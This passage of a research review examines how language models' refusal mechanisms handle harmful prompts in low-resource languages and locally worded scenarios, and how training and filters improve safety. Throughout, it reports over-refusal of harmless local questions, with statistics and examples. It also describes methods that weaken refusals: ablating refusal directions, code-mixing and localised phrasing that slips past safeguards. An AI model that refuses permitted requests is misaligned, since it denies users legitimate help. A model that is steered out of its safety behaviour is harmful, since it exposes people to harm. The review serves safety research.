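Kompella and Mahajan then selected harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered and added the harm direction at every step of its response. The model now refused 65% of them, but only 4% of the harmless prompts. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. Adding the harm direction at only one step had no lasting effect, because the addition faded within about two layers.

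They also computed a second direction from refused and answered responses, and it was almost unrelated to the harm direction. The change that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layers, where the languages had less in common. Sarvam-30B contains many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. At the middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At the last layer, this fell to two or fewer.

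The fall in overlap is only correlated with the weaker refusals, so it doesn't show that separate experts cause them. It does suggest that languages can share a mechanism for detecting harm while sharing less of the mechanism that turns detection into refusal. The model's reasoning may also make it process the languages more similarly, since it reasoned mostly in English letters even when the prompt was in an Indian language. That could make its detection of harm look more universal than it would in a model that answers directly.

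### Another language is not another culture

These experiments mostly change the language and keep the scenario the same. PolyRefuse, Ivanova's additions and *Minionese* all consist of translated English prompts, and Kompella and Mahajan also translated theirs. If the same direction governs refusal of an English prompt and its Thai translation, refusal can transfer between languages, but this doesn't show that the model would treat a harm specific to Thailand the same way.

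Oppong and colleagues come closer to that question with localised African prompts, but they only compare activations and don't test whether changing them affects refusal. Aziz and colleagues did test this on the Indonesian test set IndoSafety, in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Without intervention, Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful prompts, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. When the researchers added the direction from the ten high-resource languages to every harmful prompt, refusal rose to 71.5%, 92.7% and 62.4% respectively. That direction was computed without IndoSafety data, and none of the ten languages is Indonesian.

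The refusal mechanism can therefore respond to prompts about Indonesian harms if the signal is strong enough. But adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse a harmless question about yoga, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to detect Indonesian harms. The policy explanation may also account for some of the low initial refusal rates, because IndoSafety includes prompts about misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, which developers may not want their models to refuse.

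The researchers' classifier missed only 2.4% to 3.3% of the 1,316 prompts about sensitive matters specific to the region. This is weak evidence against the recognition explanation, because the harmless prompts in this test were translations of ordinary English instructions. A classifier could tell the two groups apart by references to Indonesian religion or politics, without any information about harm. Harmless questions about the same subjects would be a better comparison.

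Removing the refusal direction would be a more direct test than adding it. Researchers could collect Korean-language requests about *jeonse* fraud and American rental fraud that a model already refuses, then remove a direction computed from separate English prompts. If the model began to answer both kinds of request, its refusals would share a mechanism across the two settings. If it still refused the *jeonse* requests, those refusals would depend on something the English direction does not capture.

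## What happens inside a model when the same harm is worded locally?

Local wording seems to change a model's internal refusal signal very little. The best evidence comes from LoDNA, a dataset that Oppong and colleagues built in August 2026 to compare literal and locally worded versions of the same harmful prompts. Most of the refusal signal seen in English was already missing from the literal translations, and local wording removed only about one more percentage point on average. The researchers conclude that models encode the harmful ideas without connecting them to refusal, but their measurements are also compatible with models barely understanding the prompts.

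### How native speakers made the pairs

LoDNA starts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a responsible model should decline. The researchers used Google Translate to draft versions in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers, all co-authors, corrected the grammar and meaning to produce the literal prompts. They then rewrote each one the way people in their communities would phrase it, keeping the harmful intent. They followed shared guidelines, checked each other's versions and settled disagreements by discussion.

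Some of the rewrites are very light. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the only change is from *bandia* to *feki*, a colloquial word for "fake" that comes from English. Other rewrites change the meaning. In one Hausa pair, a racist question about American Indians becomes a question about people from India who were born in America.

Some of the sample prompts are also hardly malicious. One asks the model to prescribe antidepressants, and another asks about suing a competitor for defamation. A developer may not want a model to refuse these, so a weak refusal signal on them would not necessarily be a safety failure.

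### How much of the refusal signal remains

Oppong and colleagues gave the prompts to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Their main figures come from layer 16, about halfway through each model. They computed the English refusal direction, r(English), and then a matching direction in each African language, once for the literal prompts and once for the local ones. The share of the English signal that a language retains is

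retained share = [r(English) · r(language)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A share of 100% means the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction is as large as it is in English. A share of zero means there is no gap, and a negative share means harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones.

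For Twi prompts in Llama, the bottom of the fraction is 14.4152. The top is 0.8430 for literal prompts and 0.7122 for local ones:

Literal: 0.8430 / 14.4152 = 5.8%

Local: 0.7122 / 14.4152 = 4.9%

The literal translation therefore loses about 94 percentage points of the signal, and local wording removes another 0.9. The table shows the percentage of the signal retained for every combination, first for literal prompts and then for local ones.

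| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 → 2.4 | −0.6 → −2.9 | 2.1 → 1.9 | −7.4 → −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 → 4.9 | −1.6 → −3.7 | −7.4 → −7.6 | 27.3 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 → 6.6 | 1.0 → −2.2 | −1.2 → 0.5 | −1.1 → −2.3 |

Eleven of the twelve combinations retained less than 10% of the English signal, and half of the literal results were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27%. Native speakers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili, and in the sample answers Llama declined both versions of the bank account request.

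A low share can mean that harmful prompts shift the activations less than they do in English, or in a different direction. The share equals the cosine similarity of the two shifts times the ratio of their lengths. For literal Twi prompts in Llama, the similarity is 0.12 and the ratio is about 0.48. If the Twi shift had pointed in exactly the same direction as the English shift, the share would have been 48% instead of 5.8%, so most of the loss comes from the change in direction.

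Local wording lowered the share in ten of the twelve combinations, which suggests a small real effect. But all three models were given the same prompts, so these are not twelve independent results, and the study's table has no margins of error. The largest drops, 2.1 to 3.2 points, were in Hausa, where at least one prompt pair changed the target as well as the wording.

The researchers call the difference between the literal and local scores "drift". Its sign depends on the language, the model and sometimes the layer. In Llama, local Swahili prompts scored slightly higher than literal ones at layer 16 but lower in later layers. Qwen had by far the largest drift, 9.9 for Hausa, but its English signal was also much larger, at 312, so the drift was only about 3% of it.

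### Is the change of language responsible for the loss?

The harmless prompts also came from different sources depending on the language. The English ones came from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of sentences with English translations, and those in the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. The Twi direction may therefore partly reflect the difference between an ordinary sentence and a question. This could lower the retained share even if the model represented harm the same way in both languages.

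The comparison between literal and local prompts avoids this problem because the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. The small effect they found for wording is therefore more reliable than the large effect they found for language.

Aziz and colleagues used the same harmless prompts in every language and could detect harm in Swahili and Amharic. Their models included the same versions of Llama and Qwen as LoDNA, but in LoDNA, harmful Amharic prompts scored lower than harmless ones in Llama. The different harmless prompts are a likely reason, although Aziz and colleagues also computed their direction from ten languages, while LoDNA used only English.

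The choice of layer may matter too. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, with only a few active at a time. In Llama, the features that best predicted harmful answers were most informative at layer 19 for English prompts and between layers 26 and 31 for the other seven languages tested. LoDNA's main figures come from layer 16, which is earlier than any of these layers.

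English may also be a poor standard for judging whether other languages share a mechanism. In Qwen's late layers, Upadhyaya and Sikdar found a similarity of 0.68 between the harm features for Arabic and Russian, but at most about 0.25 between the safety features for English and those for any other language. Comparing each language only with English would miss what the others share. Their prompts were translated questions about technology, in languages with far more text available than Twi, so these patterns may not hold for LoDNA's languages.

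A control language would show how much of the English signal another language normally retains. German could serve, for example, because the same Llama model refuses reliably in it. If German retained only 20% of the signal, Twi's 5% would look much less dramatic. Oppong and colleagues argue that no suitable control exists because models of this size have no specific safety training in African languages, but that doesn't rule out a non-African control.

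### Do the models understand the prompts?

The claim that models encode the harmful concepts is based mainly on the similarity between the literal and local directions, which was between 0.95 and 0.996. But these directions are averages, and two averages can be very similar because the prompts share a language, a topic or a question format.

For example, suppose that the first number in a direction reflects language and topic, and the second reflects harm. If the literal direction is (10, 1) and the local one is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is about 0.98 (99/101), even though their harm signals are opposite. High similarity therefore doesn't show that a model represents either prompt as harmful.

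The highest similarity in the study, 0.996, was for Twi in Qwen. In the sample answers, Qwen replied to both versions of a Twi request in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. A model can apparently produce nearly identical activations for two prompts without understanding either, although one example can't show how often this happens.

Oppong and colleagues also point to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. In the main text, they write that Mistral clearly understood the request and complied. But in the appendix, they say the model failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the local one. Its answer to the local version promises a buyer, then mostly repeats the words of the request.

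Poor understanding is a serious alternative explanation in these languages, as it was for Yoruba in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues. Native speakers reported repetition, unintended switches between languages and, in Amharic, strings that were not real words. The researchers acknowledge that the models split Amharic into many small fragments, which could distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts.

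One result fits the connection explanation better. The researchers trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied it to prompts in the African languages. It gave the Swahili prompts in Mistral a fairly high probability of being harmful, although their retained share was about −7%. Mistral might therefore represent the harm, but not along the English refusal direction. However, classifiers of this kind can also respond to phrasing, and this one gave most Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being harmful.

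A better test would measure activations at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues compared, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the whole prompt. If the connection explanation is right, a local request that the model answers will have activations like those of harmful requests at the first position and like those of answered requests at the second. LoDNA's measurements cover only the last token of the input, so they can't show this pattern.

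### What the models answered

Oppong and colleagues had native speakers describe the models' answers, and calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for local ones. They used these methods instead of calculating an attack success rate because they consider judge models unreliable in these languages.

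The researchers interpret this as a failure to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. That is too strong, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. Llama, for instance, declined the Swahili request about the bank account by writing that it was unable to open one, without apologising. The researchers give no figure for English prompts, so it is unclear how many refusals the list would catch even where safety training works.

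These probabilities also do not follow the activation results closely. Hausa retained less of the English signal than Twi in all three models, but its average refusal probability for literal prompts was higher, at 3.6% compared with 0.2%. Local wording lowered the probability in Mistral from 1.00% to 0.87%, as expected from the activation results. In Llama, it raised the probability from 1.83% to 2.23%, even though it weakened the signal in three of the four languages.

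### Why removing the English direction can still work

Oppong and colleagues present their results as evidence against a universal representation of harm. However, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that removing the English refusal direction largely stopped models from refusing in other languages. Both findings can be correct, because the retained share measures how strongly the average harmful prompt activates the English direction, while removing that direction tests whether the refusals that do occur depend on it.

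Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 6 along the English direction. In English, harmful prompts average 12 and harmless ones 2, a gap of 10. In another language, the averages are 3.5 and 3, a gap of 0.5, so the retained share is 5%. Because individual prompts vary, a few harmful ones still score above 6, and the model refuses them. Removing the direction sets every score to zero, so the model stops refusing those prompts too, even though the retained share is low.

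The two findings occurred together in Ivanova's experiment with Bashkir. Removing the English direction eliminated most of the model's few refusals in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one. Harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in Bashkir, with a silhouette score of 0.046, compared with 0.356 in English.

The two studies also chose their prompts and layers differently. Before computing a direction, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. It then used the layer and token position where removing the direction worked best. This procedure is good at finding a refusal mechanism if one exists. Oppong and colleagues used a fixed layer and did not limit their prompts to those that models tended to refuse, so their results are better evidence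 of how weakly typical prompts activate the mechanism. The earlier study also limited its claim to languages in which models already refuse reliably, which probably excludes most of those in LoDNA.

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that change the activations. One way to do this comes from the earlier study, in which researchers took the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model answered and those it refused, then subtracted it from the activations of the answered prompts. In Korean, this cut Llama's compliance with those prompts from 100% to 21%.

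The same method could use the difference between local and literal prompts. Swahili prompts in Llama would be a good place to start, since the model seems to refuse at least some of them. If adding the difference to literal prompts that Llama refuses made it answer them, and a random change of the same size had less effect, the local wording would be weakening refusal.

### Local wording and local scenarios

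LoDNA mostly changes the wording of a request and leaves the harm the same. In one small part, the researchers went further and rewrote English prompts from a community project in Twi for a Ghanaian setting. The models' Twi answers to these prompts were about as unstable as their answers to the other prompts. In English, the models were more lenient or inconsistent with culturally familiar prompts. The researchers report no separate activation results for this part and warn that it is too small for firm conclusions.

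The small effect of wording in LoDNA therefore does not conflict with the four-language study, where adapted prompts succeeded about nine points more often than translated ones, because the adapted prompts often had a new target or a new local scheme. A model could treat *bandia* and *feki* as near-synonyms and still fail to recognise *jeonse* fraud.

Korean would make it easier to separate the effects of wording and scenario, because models understand it far better than Twi. Researchers could measure activations for a rental fraud request translated into Korean, the same request in Korean slang, and a request about *jeonse* fraud. Each would need a harmless counterpart on the same subject. If the gap in activations between harmful and harmless prompts shrank only for *jeonse* fraud, the scenario would be weakening the signal of harm. If it also shrank for the slang, wording would matter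 more than LoDNA suggests.

No later study appears to have examined activations for harms that exist only locally, or repeated LoDNA's comparison of literal and local prompts. Ivanova's study is more recent but uses only translations. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) changes activations and reports that strengthening the English refusal direction restored refusals of harmful Yoruba prompts. This supports the idea that the two languages share a usable refusal mechanism, but it does not isolate the effect of a local scenario.

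Suitable prompts already exist. Akinode and colleagues collected 343 prompts about local scenarios, but they removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the set is harder than a typical sample. *LSR* (2026) has prompts written directly in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, with culturally familiar framing. But it has only 14 test items, and it compares each local version with an English one, so the language and the framing change together.

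In an earlier study, *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) came close to examining local harms inside a model. They mixed English words into prompts in ten other languages, using 814 generic prompts and about 300 on local sensitivities, such as caste discrimination. Even before the mixing, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 27.8% of the generic prompts and 74.8% of the local ones, but the two sets contain different requests.

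Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how much each word in a prompt influenced the answer. In one example about immigrants and historical sites, the influence score of the word for "damage" fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in a mixture of Hindi and English. The model made a hostile claim about immigrants in the mixed version but not in the English one. This fits the surface-cue explanation, since a familiar alarming word had lost much of its influence. But they ran this analysis only on the generic prompts, so it is unknown whether words that signal a local harm, such as a caste insult, have much influence to begin with.

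## What makes models safer against local harms, and at what cost?

Training a model on examples of local harm usually makes it safer against similar requests, and separate filters can catch some of the requests that still get through. Some evidence also suggests that safety training on one kind of harm helps with another. But none of the studies below reports separate results for local harms from a country left out of training, and few measure how often a safer model refuses ordinary questions about local matters.

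The right remedy depends on why the model fails. If the model recognises a local harm but doesn't connect it to refusal, developers can train it on local examples or adjust its internal parts. If it doesn't recognise the harm, it needs more knowledge, or a filter that can look things up. If the developer's rules never covered the harm, someone has to write new ones.

### Training on pairs of answers

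Most of the training studies use preference training, with a preferred and a rejected answer to each request. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes this quantity smaller:

L = −log σ(β · [log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, q₊ and q₋ are its probabilities for them before training, and σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Before training, the bracket is zero and L is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is log 4 and, with β at 1, L falls to 0.22.

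*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) used this method with the Aya red-teaming dataset. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote the dataset's 7,419 harmful prompts. They labelled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if recognising it requires knowledge of a culture or its history. About a third were local. For example, one Filipino prompt demeans the Badjao, an indigenous people.

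For training, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages and had a language model write variations of them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were ordinary requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from an Aya model with 8 billion parameters. The first row is calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

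| Harms in the safety training | Local test prompts | Global test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59%, so the model seems to have learned something that applies beyond those examples. But part of the drop may come from the ordinary requests in the training data, because the comparison is with the model before any of this training. The experiment also left out only the harms labelled local. All six languages appeared in both training and testing, so no culture was left out.

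Training on local harms alone worked best, even against global harms. It is unclear why adding global examples would make the model worse against both kinds of harm. When the researchers trained only on the preferred answers, without the comparison step, the results for the three mixtures were within two points of each other. The advantage of local examples may therefore be due to chance in one training run.

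Although harmful answers fell on average, those to local prompts in French rose after training on both kinds of harm, and the researchers do not know why. Native speakers judged 30.5% of a sample of the trained model's answers harmful, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4. Training cut harmful answers by 46% according to the native speakers' ratings and by 53% according to GPT-4's.

General quality mostly improved. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 71% of the time, although translation got worse. The researchers describe the questions in this comparison as free of cultural nuances, so we can't tell from this result whether the model became wary of harmless local topics.

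### Answers based on Korean law and norms

Jung and Kim (2026), in *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, paid more attention to what a model should say when it refuses. Their guidelines for 12 categories of harm each give a core principle, criteria for when it applies, and a strategy for answering. A good answer names the relevant Korean law or norm, identifies the group at risk, and offers a lawful alternative where there is one. For example, if someone asks how to turn parents against left-leaning teachers, the preferred answer is to decline and explain how to raise a concern with the school about political bias.

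One language model wrote harmful Korean requests for the training data, and another disguised them. The researchers kept the requests that A.X-3.1, a Korean model, answered unsafely, and used those answers as the rejected ones. Three American models each wrote a safe answer following the guideline, and a judge model chose the best. The researchers kept an example only if three judge models all approved it, which left 10,000.

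They then trained six small open models and tested them on the Korean prompts from Kim and colleagues' *CAGE*. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| A.X-4.0-Light | 21.1 | 11.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | 20.2 | 13.7 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.6 | 11.2 |

The average fell from 24.5% to 17.9%, though Gemma and EXAONE barely changed. All the rejected answers came from a single Korean model, yet models from other companies improved too, so the training did more than correct one model's mistakes.

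Jung and Kim compared each model only with the same model before this training. They did not train another copy on plain refusals or translated English examples, so it is unclear whether the Korean laws and norms in the answers made any difference. The test also resembles the training. According to the conference abstract of *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, they took their list of harms from *CAGE*, which also supplied the test prompts. They did not reserve any category of harm for testing alone, and they tested no other culture.

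Average scores on Korean tests of knowledge, conversation, mathematics and programming changed very little, but such tests can miss other problems. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports stray non-Korean text in 20.7% of responses after safety training on 2,757 preference pairs based on Korean social groups, compared with 9.1% for the original model.

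*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) reports much larger safety gains. Preference training on harms from 11 cultures cut Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers from 72% to 3%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise the harms or became more cautious about the cultures in general.

### Adjusting the parts that handle a language

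In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) directly changed the parameters of a model's attention heads, small components in each layer that pass information between words. To find the heads that matter for a language, they gave the model simple exercises in that language, such as naming a country's capital, along with worked examples. They shuffled the answers in the examples to confuse the model, then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled exercises. If the correct answer became more likely, they counted that head as important.

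They also trained a copy of the model to answer harmful questions. The difference between the copy and the original shows which parameter changes made it harmful, so the researchers moved the original in the opposite direction:

new model = original − λ · (harmful copy − original)

The researchers applied the subtraction only to the chosen heads, which make up about 3% of the parameters, and λ sets the size of the change. They chose the heads with ordinary language exercises, so only the subtraction relates to harm, although they describe these heads as the ones most responsible for harmful content in each language.

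One version uses a single set of heads that matter in most of the 12 languages tested. On the MultiJail prompts, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 51% to 20% in Chinese and from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On the researchers' own test set, Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, became less safe in five languages, including Thai, where its ASR rose from 5% to 16%. Scores on two general English tests hardly changed, but neither test measures over-refusal.

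These prompts describe generic harms, many of them translated from English, so the results don't show whether the method works for local ones. The researchers also used every test language to choose the heads, so they didn't test the method on a new one. Language is a crude guide to culture, since the heads that matter for Spanish would be the same for users in Mexico and Spain. The method could still help if the subtraction weakens a general willingness to answer harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues' Indonesian results make this plausible, because strengthening a refusal direction computed from other languages made models refuse many more local prompts. The method would probably do little for a regional slur that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

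### Filters trained on adapted examples

A filter is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or harmful. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that researchers at NVIDIA built from an English safety dataset. They used one language model to pick out the examples tied to a particular culture and another to rewrite them in English for each target culture. They then translated the rewritten examples into eight languages with Google Translate and discarded any whose safety label changed in the process.

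They measured filters by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter trained on translations alone averaged 81.7 out of 100 across eight tests. Adding cultural adaptation raised this to 82.8, and further steps unrelated to culture raised it to 84.2. About four-fifths of the gain from adaptation came from two general multilingual test sets.

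On the Aya prompts, which native speakers wrote, adaptation raised the filter's score from 93.8 to 94.9. All of these prompts are harmful, so precision is always 100%, and the scores mean the filter caught about 88% of them before adaptation and 90% after. A filter that flagged everything would score 100. The result also combines global and local prompts, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter handles local harms.

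Joshi and colleagues tested filters on languages left out of training. On the team's own prompts in 17 languages, a filter trained on two languages averaged 79.1, and one trained on four averaged 84.3. Training on more languages added little. This is good evidence that filters generalise across languages, but the list of harms stayed the same, and the scores don't separate cultural prompts from general ones.

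In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated training examples from Southeast Asian topics instead of adapting English ones. They also removed examples that a simple program could label from the words alone, which cut each language's data from about a million examples to 870,000. This directly addresses the surface-cue explanation, because a filter can't learn from the removed examples that certain words always mean harm.

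On a test of Southeast Asian cultural safety, their largest filter scored 79.5 out of 100 for requests and 75.2 for answers, while Google's ShieldGemma scored 75.1 and 55.2. The new filter also did well on general safety tests without any general safety training, which fits the Aya finding that local examples can help with global harms. But its cultural test covered the same region as its training, so it can't show whether the filter would work in other regions, such as West Africa.

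### Filters that look up local facts

A filter can also search the web for knowledge it lacks. Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, began by testing three filters without web access on questions from asylum seekers. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes 30 scenarios in English and Farsi, with filter rules in both languages. When only the language of the rules changed, one filter, Glider, gave the same answer substantially different scores in 36% to 53% of cases.

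Some of the filters' mistakes involved local context. One flagged an answer about phone searches in Croatia as helping the user evade the law, although the user had asked about challenging those searches. A general safety filter could also miss real danger. Telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy sounds harmless, but it could lead to arrest or persecution.

In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) then had 35 conference participants compare filters with and without tools such as web search. The two kinds reached the same verdict 90% of the time. In one case, a search exposed a factual error that the filter without tools had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline. Filters with access to search did not always use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

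Search is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, and it needs no training examples from the culture concerned. But it can also change a verdict for the worse, and the demonstration did not measure accuracy against expert judgments. The demonstration also tested answers about asylum and similar subjects, so it doesn't show that search would help a filter recognise a coded insult or a *jeonse* fraud.

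### Would training for one society protect another?

Researchers disagree about how well models generalise from examples. Zhao, Li and colleagues use a method called CultureRL, which rewards models for following stated cultural norms. They argue that learning from examples often fails to generalise, especially for cultures with little data. The Aya results are more encouraging but don't settle the question.

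A better test would use a catalogue of local harms from ten countries, like the one in *XL-SafetyBench*. Researchers could train a model on harms from nine countries and test it on the tenth, then repeat this for each country. They could train a second model on the same number of generic harms to see whether local examples help more than generic ones. They would also need to ask harmless questions about the tenth country to measure over-refusal.

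Neuwinger and colleagues have built data that could support part of this. Their training prompts cover 44 languages and their main test covers 60, so at least 16 test languages are absent from training. They also keep every variation of a test prompt out of the training data, so a model can't succeed just because it has seen the same request in another language.

### What the remedies cost

Safer models don't always refuse harmless requests more often. In Neuwinger and colleagues' main test, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both answered fewer than 1% of harmful prompts unsafely, but Qwen refused 3.5% of harmless prompts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. The true rates of over-refusal may be lower, because native speakers agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

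Extra caution particularly risks blocking harmless questions about ordinary local subjects. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that filters often fail to separate sensitive content from content that is clearly safe or harmful. Suppose 10,000 people ask about an ethnic conflict and 50 of them want to stir up violence. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 45 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Leading closed models already refuse harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, and extra caution could make these wrongful refusals worse.

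Jung and Kim discarded harmless requests when building their training data, and they support their claim about avoiding over-refusal only with examples. One of their preferred answers refuses to help argue that research funding should favour Korean citizens over foreigners, though many people would consider that an ordinary policy debate.

**Native expertise.** Automatic methods are cheap because they use few people, so few people check the results. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers review 3,200 of several million examples. The reviewers rated 8% as low quality, with problems in both the writing and the labels, and most of these were in Burmese. Errors are therefore most common where data is already scarce, so spreading reviewers evenly across languages is probably a mistake.

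**Stereotypes.** A model that adapts examples to a culture has to decide what is typical of it. In one example from *CultureGuard*, a request for jokes about Jews becomes a request for jokes about Sikhs. This may teach a filter to recognise a real form of prejudice, but it can also associate an ethnic group with a single kind of insult. Neuwinger and colleagues generate one list of local groups, events and institutions per language, which can't adequately represent all the countries where people speak Arabic or Spanish. One of the filters that Mozilla.ai tested assumed that a user was Syrian even though the request gave no nationality.

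Jung and Kim suggest that researchers elsewhere could reuse their method by replacing the list of harms and the guideline. But in a country that bans criticism of its rulers, the same method could train a model to refuse such criticism and cite the law as the reason. Even in a democracy like South Korea, a true statement can count as criminal defamation, so a model that followed the law too closely might refuse to help someone describe abuse by an employer.

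Developers already make such choices. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists historical events and social issues among the sensitive Korean topics used to train a Korean model. Publishing the guidelines would let people in the country challenge them.
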